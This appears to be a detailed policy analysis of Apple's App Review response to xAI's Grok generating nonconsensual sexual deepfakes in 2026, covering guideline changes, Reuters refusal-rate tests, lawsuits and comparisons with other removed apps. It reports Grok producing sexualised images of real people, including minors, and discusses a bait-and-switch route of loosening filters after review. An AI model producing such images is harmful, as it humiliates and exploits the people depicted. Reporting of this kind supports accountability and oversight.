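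The new guideline 2.5.19 concerns apps that look harmless during review but reveal something else after approval, a tactic known as bait-and-switch. すまほん!!'s *審査後に「変身」する悪質アプリ、ついにアップルが強硬策* (2026) summarizes the rule in Japanese. An app may not contain hidden, dormant or undocumented features, and what it does must be clear to both users and App Review. If a developer tries to conceal such a feature in the app's code, for example by scrambling it so that reviewers cannot read it, Apple can remove the app and terminate the developer's account. Much of this repeats 2.3.1(a) from the year before, and the main addition is the specific warning about concealed code.

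Apple also rewrote the introduction to section 5. If an app facilitates human trafficking or child exploitation, Apple will now block it from alternative marketplaces as well as remove it from its own store. This narrows the gap in Europe for those apps, but not for apps that make sexual deepfakes of adults.

Apple said in its announcement of the new wording, which Tsai quotes, that it had long prohibited pornographic apps, including those that make explicit images of real people without their consent. Tsai considers this an admission that the problem was enforcement, since Apple responded to breaches of an existing rule by rewording it. His criticism is stronger for dedicated nudify apps, which 1.1.4 clearly covered, than for Grok, because the old rules were unclear about general-purpose chatbots and about images that were sexual but not explicit.

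Some coverage links the October changes to Grok. Rechsteiner reports that MacRumors suspected they were partly aimed at Grok. He dates Apple's threat to April, which is when the public learned of it. IT之家's *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on 9to5Mac, lists Grok among several background controversies, with investigations of nudify apps and a demand from San Francisco officials that Apple remove eight of them. These are reporters' inferences about Apple's motives. The nudify apps are at least as likely a cause, because Apple's announcement names "nudification" and bait-and-switch was never the main complaint against Grok.

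If the new 1.2 had been in force in January, Apple would have had a much clearer basis for acting against the Grok app. The developer could hardly have argued that a picture the model made at a user's request was not user-generated content, and Apple could have cited the lack of consent directly instead of relying on the word "creepy" or on a definition of pornography. The outcome might well have been the same, since Apple found both apps in violation under the old wording. Apple's published changes refer to "intimate" imagery, so a developer could still claim that a picture of a woman in a bikini is not covered.

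Guideline 2.5.19 would probably have made no difference, because neither the spicy mode nor the photo-editing feature was hidden from Apple. The rule could matter if xAI showed reviewers a strict version of Grok and relaxed it after approval. Even then, Apple would have to treat a looser filter as an undocumented feature. The warning about concealed code would not help, because xAI would make the change on its servers, not in the app.

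## Did Apple's threat change what Grok would produce?

Apple's threat probably led xAI to tighten the Grok app's restrictions, since Apple approved the app only after rejecting a version and seeing further changes. But reporters were still finding sexual deepfakes made with Grok months later. The better-known restrictions, which X introduced on 9 and 14 January, had several other likely causes.

### The restrictions and their dates

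On 9 January, X limited Grok's image editing to paying users. Futurism noted in its timeline of the scandal that subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in images, and that Grok's website still generated graphic images for free.

X announced broader limits on Wednesday 14 January. Channels TV's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) quotes the statement, in which X said it had taken "technological measures" to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. This restriction applied to subscribers too. Only subscribers could now create or edit any image through that account, which X called an extra layer of protection. X also said it would stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in countries where such images are illegal, but it did not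 name the countries.

The announcement's wording did not cover the separate Grok app or the website. The editing block applied to "the Grok account". *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quoted wording that applied the country blocks to "the Grok account and in Grok in X". Bloomberg's headline, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), suggested a broader block on the chatbot as a whole. The Washington Times (2026) wrote on 15 January that, according to multiple reports, the editing block was not yet working even on X.

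The other events of those weeks have dates, but Apple's steps are undated, except that it had approved the changed Grok app by 30 January.

| January 2026 | Changes to X and Grok | Pressure from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | X limits Grok's image editing to paying users | Three senators ask Apple and Google to remove both apps |
| 10–11 | | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocks Grok |
| 12 | | Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, announces an investigation |
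| 14 | X announces the editing block and the country blocks | California's attorney general opens an investigation; 28 groups write to Apple and Google |
| 16 | | California's attorney general orders X and xAI to stop generating explicit images without consent |
| 26 | | The European Commission announces an investigation of X; Pennsylvania publicises a demand to xAI from 35 attorneys general |
| By 30 | xAI has changed the Grok app again, and Apple has approved it | |

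### Did Apple instigate the changes?

MacRumors called Apple "the instigator of the changes". Other sites credited Apple with less. 9to5Mac wrote that Apple's letter helps explain the January restrictions, and The Next Web said the letter explains them. Social Media Today instead attributed the changes to threatened bans in various regions.

If Apple did prompt the first limit, it most likely contacted xAI between 3 January, when X had not yet announced any fixes, and 9 January. The national blocks cannot have caused that limit, because Indonesia imposed its block a day after X introduced the limit. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), an Associated Press report, nevertheless presents the limit as a response to the blocks. Threats of a ban could still have contributed. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes several countries threatening to suspend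 X and Grok unless the company removed the capability.

The content of the restrictions is better evidence of what prompted them than their timing. A block that applies only where an image is illegal looks like a response to governments. Apple's rules on offensive and sexual content do not vary by country in that way, and Apple would have had little reason to accept a fix that left the same images available to iPhone owners elsewhere. The paid-only limit is also an odd response to Apple, because its rules make no exception for paying customers. According to Kapoor, xAI meant the limit to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool.

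The editing block fits Apple's account more closely. X announced it for Grok's account on X, not for the separate Grok app, and Apple passed X but failed the app. If X passed because of the block, Apple made that decision on or after 14 January, which leaves about two weeks for the warning, the further changes and the approval. But Apple may have been reviewing a change that X had made under pressure from others.

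The changes xAI made to the Grok app after Apple's warning are the least documented, because neither company has described them publicly.

Dated messages between Apple and xAI would settle much of this, especially alongside xAI's records of when and why it changed Grok's filters. So would repeated tests from January that sent the same requests through the iPhone app, the Android app and the website in several countries. Apple would be the obvious cause if Grok had become stricter only on iPhones, and governments would be if it had become stricter only in countries that threatened a ban. A simultaneous change everywhere would be harder to interpret, since xAI can respond to a complaint from Apple by changing its servers for everyone.

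### Tests of Grok after the restrictions

In the most systematic of the published tests, nine Reuters reporters checked whether Grok would make sexualised images after being told that the subject did not consent (*Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). The six men and three women, in the United States and Britain, gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked it to show the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses.

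They did this twice. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carried the report at length, gives the results:

- **14 to 16 January:** Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts, or 82 percent. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned it that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person.
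- **27 to 28 January:** Grok produced them in response to 29 of 43 prompts, or 67 percent.

With so few prompts, a fall this large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if Grok had not changed. According to LexisNexis' copy of *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, Reuters could not tell whether the cause was a new model, a new policy or randomness, and xAI did not answer its questions about changes between the two rounds.

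Many of the failures may not have been refusals. Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times across both rounds, but only seven times did it reply that the request was inappropriate. In other cases it did not respond, gave a generic error, or made pictures of a different, apparently invented person.

The reporters also sent the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. AI companies were therefore already able to make their systems refuse these requests in January 2026. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their results do not show whether Grok would have produced either.

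It is unclear whether the second round tested the app Apple approved. Reuters published the results on 3 February, after the date of Apple's letter, but its reporters finished testing on 28 January. Apple could have approved Grok on the 29th or 30th, so they may have tested a version that Apple was still refusing. The accounts of the test also refer to "the Grok chatbot" without specifying the iPhone app. If Apple had already approved Grok, the approved version was still fulfilling most of these requests.

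Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) called the safeguards "flimsy" but accepted that they stopped some of the more obvious misuse. The headline points to a weakness in many checks of Grok, because most of the January victims were women and a safeguard that works for them may not work for everyone.

In April, well after Apple's approval, NBC News reported finding dozens of AI-made sexual images and videos of real people on X. Users had posted them publicly over the previous month, according to the report as quoted by NCOSE (2026), a US campaign group against sexual exploitation. 9to5Mac reports that Grok had edited women into more revealing clothing, including towels, sports bras and skintight costumes. NBC also found that the volume was far lower than in January.

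NBC's figure is a count of the examples its reporters found, not a rate, so the true number on X could be much higher. Researchers had estimated the January totals from large samples of Grok's public images. The decline is still real, because the reporters could not have missed images at anything like the January rate. But NBC was looking at X, where Apple had accepted the changes first. Its count is weaker evidence about the separate Grok app, where images are private by default.

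IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that a WIRED investigation in June found sexualised images and videos of famous women on Grok's website. xAI and X did not reply to questions about the material but removed it soon afterwards. Some of it could have been made before Apple's approval, since the reported hosting does not show when it was created. However, Social Media Today summarised the investigation as finding that Grok was still generating deepfake nudes. If so, the problem went beyond the revealing clothes that NBC described.

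### What "substantially improved" can mean

xAI describes its safeguards more confidently than these results support. In November, a spokesperson for the company, now named SpaceX Super Intelligence, gave its fullest account so far, which Silverman (2026) quoted at length in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. The company said it "acted promptly" to tighten Grok's protections after people misused it earlier in the year. It said it uses classifiers, programs that sort content into allowed and forbidden, to check every prompt before Grok makes an image and every output afterwards. It also said it keeps adjusting these protections as abusers change tactics, takes action against accounts and notifies the police.

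A company can check every image and still let some through, because classifiers make mistakes and someone has to decide what counts as a violation. The spokesperson said the protections are designed to refuse "explicit" images of minors or real people, the same narrow word that X used in April. The safeguards could therefore have been working as intended when they allowed some of the images Reuters and NBC found, such as pictures of people in bikinis or towels.

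Apple's phrase "substantially improved" has the same difficulty, because Apple gave no measure. It could mean that Grok refused more often when Apple's reviewers asked for a forbidden image, that it no longer made fully nude pictures, or that xAI had added the filter and reporting tools that guideline 1.2 requires. Only the first would necessarily lower the share of requests Grok fulfilled in a test like Reuters'. An app could satisfy Apple in the second or third way and still put real people into bikinis on request.

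Apple does not seem to have insisted that xAI drop its adult mode. SpaceX still listed "'Spicy' Imagine Mode" among the features of its AI products when it filed for its IPO, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. The filing became public in May, more than three months after the approval. SpaceX was describing its products in general, so the iPhone version may have been more limited.

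A large improvement in the refusal rate can also leave many victims because so many people use Grok. Oregon's November complaint cites a SpaceX figure of about 117 million monthly users of Grok's AI features as of 31 March, Silverman reports. If one in ten thousand of them got a single sexual deepfake past the safeguards each month, they would produce about 11,700 images a month. No one outside the company knows the real rate, and in the quoted passages Apple did not tell the senators whether it had asked for one.

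### What a law with fines did

Apple's threat can be compared with a law in Minnesota, where the legislature voted in the spring to ban technology that creates realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, with a fine of $500,000 for each violation. xAI sued a few days before the ban took effect on 1 August. Griffith (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s AI company sues Minnesota Attorney General Ellison over nudification ban* that the company argued the law violated free speech and would also cover satire, such as an AI picture of President Trump and his cabinet bare-chested in a pool.

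xAI told the court that the law left it "no practical choice but to restrict Grok Imagine's image-editing features", as Engadget's *xAI is challenging a new Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps* quotes the complaint. So six months after Apple's approval, by xAI's own account, there were further restrictions it could impose and had not. A company asking a court to block a law has every reason to exaggerate the burden, and some of the extra restrictions would have covered harmless pictures. But a fine for each image gives a developer a reason to keep improving its filters, while Apple's threat lost much of its force once Apple had approved the app.

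The Minnesota law's own effect is hard to judge because courts intervened. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reported that a federal appeals court put the law on hold. In September the trial judge refused to block it for the duration of the case, and it remained in effect, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Comparing Grok's output in Minnesota with its output in a neighbouring state would show whether xAI followed through.

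### Investigations and state lawsuits

Several of the January investigations continued after the restrictions. X had already announced both sets of limits when the 35 attorneys general asked xAI for what the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI Demanding Change* (2026) calls "additional action". In late April, inquiries were still open in Canada, Britain, Brazil and California, though an open inquiry does not establish that anyone broke the law. French prosecutors had summoned Musk, who did not appear. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that SpaceX had warned prospective investors that it could lose access to markets because of such inquiries.

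Private claimants have also sued. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, which was opposing xAI in court, listed several cases in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026): a class action by five children who say people used their photographs to make abuse images with Grok Imagine, claims by two Arkansas families about their daughters, and a suit by a British member of parliament. According to the brief, SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims.

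On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against SpaceX and its subsidiaries. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they were the first US states to sue over Grok's sexual images. Both suits rely on consumer protection law, so the central accusation is that the companies misled the public about safety. *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026), written for Oregon's justice department, accuses them of promoting X and Grok "as safe while failing to prevent" the images. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and a court order against further ones.

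Oregon alleges that Grok lacked industry-standard protections, including adequate testing before release, filters on prompts and outputs, and independent evaluation. The company's November statement describes such filters. Both could be true if xAI added or strengthened them after January, so the date of each safeguard is likely to matter in court.

The complaints add limited new evidence about Grok's behaviour because, as OPB notes, both draw heavily on investigative journalism. Oregon cites other people's tests showing that Grok still made sexualised images after 14 January, and courts have yet to rule on the state's claims.

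Oregon also cites figures on reports to the CyberTipline, the US clearing house for suspected online child exploitation. Silverman writes that combined reports from xAI and X rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. The state treats the rise as evidence of weak safeguards, but it could also reflect better detection, and the total includes reports from X that may have nothing to do with Grok. xAI points to its reports as proof of enforcement, but according to the complaint, fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 it has submitted since 2025 initially contained enough information for investigators to act on.

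Virginia's most relevant allegation is that X's statements about the new limits announced on 14 January were "false, deceptive or misleading", partly because people could still make sexual images of others without their consent through the separate Grok app and the website. Apple's letter gives this some support, because Apple rejected the Grok app in the same round of reviews in which it passed X. But the letter does not support the allegation for the period after Apple's approval, or show that X intended to mislead.

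## Why did Apple keep both apps in the store and the threat private?

Apple has not publicly explained either decision. The quoted parts of its letter describe only what it did, so any account of its motives is inferred from its behaviour. The secrecy is easier to explain than the decision to keep the apps, because Apple usually warns developers in private and tends to comment only once it has removed something. Apple gave xAI longer than it gave the developers of Parler or ICEBlock, and no public evidence shows whether it did so because xAI was making changes or because Apple was wary of a fight with Musk.

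### The case for a private warning

A private warning can get a developer to fix an app. Apple's warning probably did this with Grok, though the fixes left large gaps. Apple also kept its strongest sanctions in reserve. If it had removed Grok at the start, xAI might have focused on contesting the decision or sending people to the website, which Apple doesn't control.

Secrecy also makes it easier for a developer to back down. When Apple threatened to remove the social network Parler in January 2021, BuzzFeed News obtained the email the same day. Parler's chief executive, John Matze, wrote on Parler that "we will not cave to pressure from anti-competitive actors", and Apple removed the app a day later. Matze might have refused anyway, but it is hard for a chief executive to comply the day after saying that in public.

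Removing the apps would have hurt people who used them lawfully. Apple described the effects of removal in a 2025 message to the developer of ICEBlock. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reproduced the message in the *Amended Complaint* (2026) it filed for him in a lawsuit against US officials. According to the complaint, people who already had the app could not download it again or restore it from a backup, and they would get no more updates, including security fixes. Apple would also cancel any subscriptions that renew automatically. Because X is so widely used, removing it would have affected a great many people who had never asked Grok to undress anyone.

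This argument is weaker for the separate Grok app, since its users could have switched to another chatbot or to Grok's own website. Apple could have removed Grok and kept X, and Grok is the only one of the two it is known to have threatened to remove.

Removing X would also have publicly blocked iPhone owners from installing a major venue for political argument, and some people opposed removal for that reason. Tim Sweeney, chief executive of the games company Epic and a longtime opponent of Apple's control over iPhone apps, responded to reports of the senators' request by arguing for "open platforms". Without them, he wrote, politicians would keep demanding that gatekeepers "censor all of their political opponents". PC Gamer also quoted him arguing that every major AI had gone off the rails at some point and that singling out an opponent's company was "basic crony capitalism". His comments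 drew a backlash, and he tried to clarify them, according to *Why have comments from the Epic Games CEO on Grok AI triggered* (ZT, 2026).

His comparison with other AI companies is weak because three rival systems refused every request in Reuters' January tests. His objection to gatekeepers is more serious, but it does not support what Apple did. A company that makes a secret threat is also using its power over the store, and outsiders have less chance to object to a secret threat than to a public one.

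### The case against

While Apple negotiated, people could still download Grok, and the App Store's search helped them find it. *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, includes a screenshot of a January search for "nudify" in which Grok is the first result after an advertisement for another app that can digitally undress people. Apple probably could have changed that result without removing any apps. Google has since restricted searches for such terms in its store, according to Digital Trends' *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*.

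Apple's silence also kept useful information from people affected by the images. A parent deciding whether a child could have Grok might have seen the news coverage, but could not have known that Apple had found that the app broke its rules. Apple promotes its store as a safe place to get apps, so its finding would have mattered to parents who had ignored the press. The best argument for secrecy, that it helps a negotiation, stopped applying once Apple had approved the new version. Apple still said nothing publicly for more than ten weeks, until NBC News obtained the letter.

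Removing an app also doesn't rule out a fix. Apple took the blogging network Tumblr out of the store in 2018 because it was hosting child sexual abuse material, and let it return once it had cleaned up, according to iDrop News' *Is Apple’s ‘Safe’ App Store a Myth?*. Parler also came back after changing its moderation. Removal puts more commercial pressure on a developer than rejecting an update does.

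Critics also say Apple would have treated a less powerful developer more harshly. According to heise online, they think Apple enforces its rules more consistently against individual developers and startups. iDrop News contrasts the ban on ICEBlock, a small reporting app, with the private warning to "an AI powerhouse".

### How Apple treated other apps

Apple's handling of several other apps offers a partial test of that charge.

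| App | Notice before removal | Time allowed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parler, January 2021 | An email demanding a moderation plan | 24 hours | Removed the next day; cleared to return in April |
| ICEBlock, October 2025 | None, according to its developer | None | Removed the day the Justice Department demanded it; not restored |
| Nudify apps, January 2026 | Unknown for the apps removed; Apple warned the developers of some others | Unknown; the removals came about a week after outsiders contacted Apple | 28 removed, two of them later restored |
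| Grok, January 2026 | A demand for a moderation plan, then a warning after a rejection | No deadline in the quoted passages | Stayed in the store; Apple approved a changed version |

Apple began with Parler much as it later did with Grok. It cited complaints, found violations of guidelines 1.1 and 1.2, rejected the app and demanded a "moderation improvement plan". Its email mentioned "prior conversations with App Review", so Parler had probably heard about the problem before Apple set the 24-hour deadline. Apple sent the email on a Friday and removed the app on Saturday (Gurman, 2021, *Apple boots conservative social site Parler from App Store*). Parler had just become the most downloaded free app in the store (Gurman and Day, 2021). Apple is therefore willing to remove a popular app, although Parler was much smaller than X.

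Apple may have had reasons other than favouritism for giving Parler one day and xAI longer. Apple told Parler it had received accusations that people used the app to plan the attack on the US Capitol two days earlier, and that users appeared to be planning further illegal and dangerous activities. Matze had also said he did not feel responsible for what users posted, whereas xAI was sending Apple revised versions. But sexual images of children are an emergency too, and it is hard to see why Apple could not have set xAI a deadline of a few days.

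The rest of the Parler case suggests that Apple's secrecy over Grok was fairly normal. Apple declined to comment on its ultimatum to Parler, and the public knows of it only because BuzzFeed News obtained it. Apple later rejected an attempt by Parler to return, Fortune (2021) reported, citing documents obtained by Bloomberg. In April Apple told Republican Senator Mike Lee and Republican Representative Ken Buck that Parler could return, according to Hendrix (2021) in *Document*. SlashGear's *Apple Allows Parler Back Into App Store After New Moderation Promises* quotes the letter, in which Apple named the rules Parler had broken and called its moderation "clearly inadequate". So Apple had explained a contested decision to members of Congress before it wrote to the three Democratic senators about Grok.

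ICEBlock alerted its users to reported sightings of immigration officers within five miles. EFF's complaint says that Apple's reviewers and lawyers examined the app for about five weeks before approving it in April 2025. Trump administration officials began attacking it publicly on 30 June, but Apple left it in the store for another three months. Bloomberg Government's *Apple Pulls ICE-Tracking Apps on Justice Department’s Urging* reported that on 2 October the Justice Department urged Apple to remove it. Apple did so the same day. More than a million people had signed up by then. The developer, Joshua Aaron, asked Apple to reverse the decision, and Apple refused the next day.

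Apple told Aaron that ICEBlock broke guideline 1.1.1 because it gave information that "can be used to harm" officers. The same guideline comes closest to describing a sexual deepfake. Aaron's lawyers point out that the published rule refers to apps that are "likely to" cause harm, a higher standard. Grok would clearly have failed the lower standard, since people were already using it to humiliate identifiable women. If Apple applied the lower standard to ICEBlock and the published one to Grok, its critics are right that it enforces its rules selectively.

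The two apps differ, however. Apple objected to ICEBlock's purpose, so a moderation plan could not have saved it, whereas Grok can still work as a chatbot without undressing people in images. Apple also had a specific concern about officers' safety. A week before it removed ICEBlock, a gunman had killed two detainees at an immigration office in Dallas, and Apple cited that shooting in a July 2026 letter to Representative Jamie Raskin, a Democrat who is investigating the removal. Raskin replied that there was "no evidence" that the attack involved such apps (Sellers, 2026, *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety*).

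Less is known about Red Dot, the other app the senators named. In its public statement in October 2025, Apple mentioned only ICEBlock and "similar apps", and did not say what notice their developers had received. It never made a public statement about Grok.

The clearest difference between ICEBlock and Grok may be who asked Apple to remove them. Tsai (2025) argues in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store* that Apple generally removes apps that governments dislike, even lawful ones. He cites a 2011 campaign by Democratic senators, including the majority leader, against apps that showed drivers where police were checking for drunk driving. Apple first defended those apps as good for public safety, then banned them after senators questioned one of its executives at a hearing. The three senators who wrote about Grok were in the minority party and could not call such a hearing themselves. But government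 pressure only partly explains Apple's decisions, because Apple has removed other apps, including Parler, without any known government demand.

In a later case, the Trump administration also pushed Apple to remove Eyes Up, an app that archives immigration officers' activity. A judge found that those demands had probably violated the First Amendment, according to AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026). In November the government agreed to stop pressing Apple and Meta over the app, according to The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026). The case concerned a different app, and the judge ruled on the government's conduct, not Apple's. But if Apple removed ICEBlock mainly because of similar pressure, the removal is weak evidence of how Apple treats small developers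 in general.

**Nudify apps** are the fairest comparison, because Apple dealt with them in the same month as Grok and under the same rules. The Tech Transparency Project (TTP) identified 47 of them in Apple's store. TTP and the broadcaster CNBC contacted Apple, which said the following Monday that it had removed 28, according to Apple World Today's *Apple and Google’s app stores continue to host dozens of ‘nudify’ apps* (2026). TTP counted 27 removals. ForkLog's *Apple and Google Remove AI ‘Undressing’ Apps from Stores* adds that two apps returned after their problems were fixed.

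Apple removed those two developers' apps and restored them after the developers fixed them, while Grok stayed in the store throughout, as the critics would expect. But Apple sometimes warns small developers first too, much as it warned xAI. It told the developers of other apps on the list that it would remove the apps unless they dealt with their violations. In July, it removed three apps that San Francisco's city attorney had complained about and gave four others a chance to comply.

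Apple has not published its reasons for choosing which apps to remove, so it is unclear whether it treated xAI better than other developers. Some of the apps TTP tested offered ready-made templates for undressing people, while others were general image generators or face-swapping tools that produced nudity when asked. If Apple removed the template apps and warned the makers of the general tools, it treated Grok like any other general tool. But xAI received better treatment if Apple removed general tools from little-known companies without a warning.

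Apple was also more open about the nudify apps. In the last week of January, it told CNBC how many it had removed and that it had warned other developers. It made no similar statement about X and Grok, though it could have done so briefly without disclosing the details of its talks with xAI. This is possibly because the nudify statement described action Apple had already taken, while a statement on Grok would have shown that an app it considered in violation was still in the store.

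### The lawsuit from Musk's companies

The apps' developer was already suing Apple. On 11 August 2025 Musk accused Apple of making it impossible for any AI company except OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to rank first in the App Store. Fortune reported that he promised "immediate legal action" by xAI and complained that Apple had left X and Grok out of its "Must Have" recommendations (*Musk says he's suing Apple for not featuring X and Grok*, 2025).

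X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI later that month in Fort Worth, Texas, seeking billions of dollars. They mainly complained that Apple had built ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system and shut out rival chatbots. Apple and OpenAI denied the claims and said their arrangement had never been exclusive (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*). The suit was still under way when Apple reviewed Grok in January.

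Apple had reason to be careful because Musk's companies were arguing that it favoured ChatGPT over its competitors, and removing one of those competitors would have given them a new example. A company in that position might be expected to cite published rules, object in writing, give the developer a chance to fix each problem, and avoid public comments that its opponent could quote in court. What is known of Apple's conduct fits this.

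But it fits other explanations equally well. Apple had taken the same first steps with Parler more than four years before the lawsuit, so the suit is not needed to explain why Apple privately demanded a moderation plan. At most, it might explain why xAI got more time. The suit did not stop Apple from rejecting Grok, even though X and xAI were already complaining about slow reviews. It could also have pushed Apple towards removal, since Senator Ron Wyden's office had publicised the senators' warning that inaction would undermine Apple's claims in court about the safety of its store.

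On 14 September 2026, X and xAI (by then called SpaceXAI) asked the court to permanently dismiss their antitrust claims against Apple, and the judge agreed the same day. *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (Katz, 2026) reports that Apple did not oppose the request and that the case against OpenAI continues. The filing gave no reasons and did not say whether there was a settlement, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026) reports that the judge refused OpenAI's request to see the terms. Apple had approved Grok more than seven months before the dismissal, and no public evidence connects the dismissal with Apple's handling of the app.

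### Money and fear of Musk

Apple also had a financial interest in keeping the apps. TTP notes that Apple and Google take up to 30 percent of in-app purchases such as subscriptions. After X restricted Grok's image editing to paying users on 9 January, Apple stood to earn a share whenever someone subscribed through the iPhone app to use the feature. If Apple had removed the apps on the terms it gave ICEBlock, it would also have ended the subscriptions it was already earning from.

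Apple risked losing commission when it rejected Grok. It would have been expected to leave both apps alone if commission had decided the matter. It also removed 28 nudify apps, and many of the apps on TTP's list sold subscriptions too. None of the reports on the letter gives Apple's earnings from X or Grok, or cites a document or an Apple employee linking the commission to its decision.

Commentators more often blamed fear of Musk. Apple rejected his app and threatened to remove it, so it was not too frightened to confront him. But it did both in private and set no deadline, which could reflect milder caution about Musk or an ordinary preference for settling problems with developers quietly. Only Apple's internal records could show which mattered more.

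## What does the letter reveal about App Review, and what does it leave out?

Apple's letter supports a few firm conclusions about how App Review works, but outsiders cannot use it to check whether Apple judged Grok correctly, because the published parts contain Apple's decisions and almost none of the evidence behind them. Apple's yearly statistics and EU filings don't provide that evidence either, since they give totals rather than details of individual cases.

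### What an outsider can infer

Complaints and press coverage can almost certainly lead Apple to review an app already in its store. NBC's paraphrase links both to Apple's first contact with the developers. Apple (2021) had already told Congress, in its letter about Parler, that a review may start after customer complaints, reports from authorities, social media posts or press reports.

It is less certain that Apple's own monitoring had missed the problem, since Apple may have raised it with xAI earlier without telling the senators. Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), filed under the EU's Digital Services Act, describes software that looks for apps that change their function after approval and scans customer reviews for signs of trouble. Neither method is likely to catch sexual deepfakes that people make in private, because the person who asked for the image has no reason to complain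 in a review.

Apple very probably judges what an AI system produces as well as the app's code. The complaints were about images Grok produced, and Apple asked for a plan to moderate content rather than a software fix. But Apple may have checked only that Grok had the required safeguards, not how often they worked.

Apple had described its role more narrowly a few months earlier. In *App Store* (2025), a risk assessment for European regulators, it wrote that it "cannot reasonably be expected to monitor and police" what users post in other companies' apps, and that its role was to require developers to moderate and to enforce that requirement. The Grok case fits this description if Apple steps in only when a developer's moderation has visibly failed. But to decide that Grok had "substantially improved", Apple almost certainly had to look at some of Grok's output or rely on xAI's description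 of it.

Apple can also reach different verdicts on two apps from one owner, since it stated that X had passed and Grok had not. It reviews each app separately, even when the same AI model makes the pictures in both. It is unclear why the verdicts differed. xAI may have restricted the two apps differently, or Apple may expect less of a social network than of an image generator.

The least supported inference from the letter is that Apple approves an app once it has substantially improved. Apple wrote that Grok had done so and that it "therefore" approved the submission. Under Apple's June guidelines, a removed app can similarly return once its developer can show improvements. If improvement is the test, an app that starts out very bad could pass while still producing more abuse than a rival that Apple rejects. But Apple was summarising a long exchange for senators, and one sentence in the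 letter may not describe its policy.

### What is missing

The passages NBC quoted leave out seven details that an outsider would need. Apple may have included some of them elsewhere in the letter.

| Missing detail | What outsiders cannot check without it |
|---|---|
| Dates | How long Apple offered Grok after finding it in violation, and how many people downloaded it in that time |
| Rule numbers | Whether Apple applied the same rule in the same way to other apps |
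| How reviewers tested Grok | Whether the tests could have caught the images people were making |
| The pass mark | Whether images that reporters found later mean Apple made a mistake |
| The moderation plan | Whether xAI did what it promised |
| Who decided | Whether xAI went through the ordinary process or got special attention from executives |
| Monitoring after approval | Whether Grok stayed as strict as it was on the day Apple approved it |

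The one hint about the rules comes from The Next Web, which wrote that Apple found both apps in violation of guidelines that prohibit "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" content. That is the language of guideline 1.1, but the reporter may have taken it from Apple's website and not from the letter.

The missing test matters because an image generator may refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. If Grok fulfilled one forbidden request in ten, a reviewer who tried ten requests would have about a 35 percent chance of seeing no violation. A reviewer who tried 50 would almost certainly see at least one. The result could also depend on the wording, the country, the sex of the person in the photograph and whether the reviewer had a paid account.

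Apple has not disclosed the standard Grok had to meet to pass App Review. While that standard is secret, no later finding can prove Apple wrong, even if the test itself was good. If Apple required Grok to refuse every request to sexualise a real person, the images NBC found in April would mean that App Review had missed something or that Grok had since become less strict. If Apple required only far fewer violations than before, the same images would be consistent with a correct decision.

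Apple has described who can take part in such decisions, but not who took part in this one. In 2021 it wrote that an Executive Review Board of experts and senior employees may consider apps that raise complex or new issues. According to PPC Land's *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions*, Apple's EU report for the first half of 2026 describes a chain from App Review to the App Store's legal team and then to that board. Grok raised a new issue and its developer was suing Apple, so lawyers and executives probably took part. Without a record of the decision, outsiders can't tell whether the lawsuit influenced it.

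### What Apple told Congress about Parler

Apple disclosed several of these details in its 2021 letter about Parler. Besides naming the rules that Parler had broken, it described the kinds of posts its reviewers had found, gave examples to the lawmakers' staff and said when it had demanded better moderation. It said it had set a short deadline because the violations were serious and it had already warned Parler several times. It also said that App Review, the App Review Board and the Executive Review Board had all taken part in the decision to remove the app.

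A letter about Grok like the one Apple wrote about Parler would have shown whether Apple acted before the senators wrote, which rules it applied, whether it set a deadline and whether senior executives were involved. It would still have left some questions open. In the Parler letter, Apple told lawmakers that Parler had proposed changes to its app and moderation practices, but did not describe them or explain how much improvement was enough.

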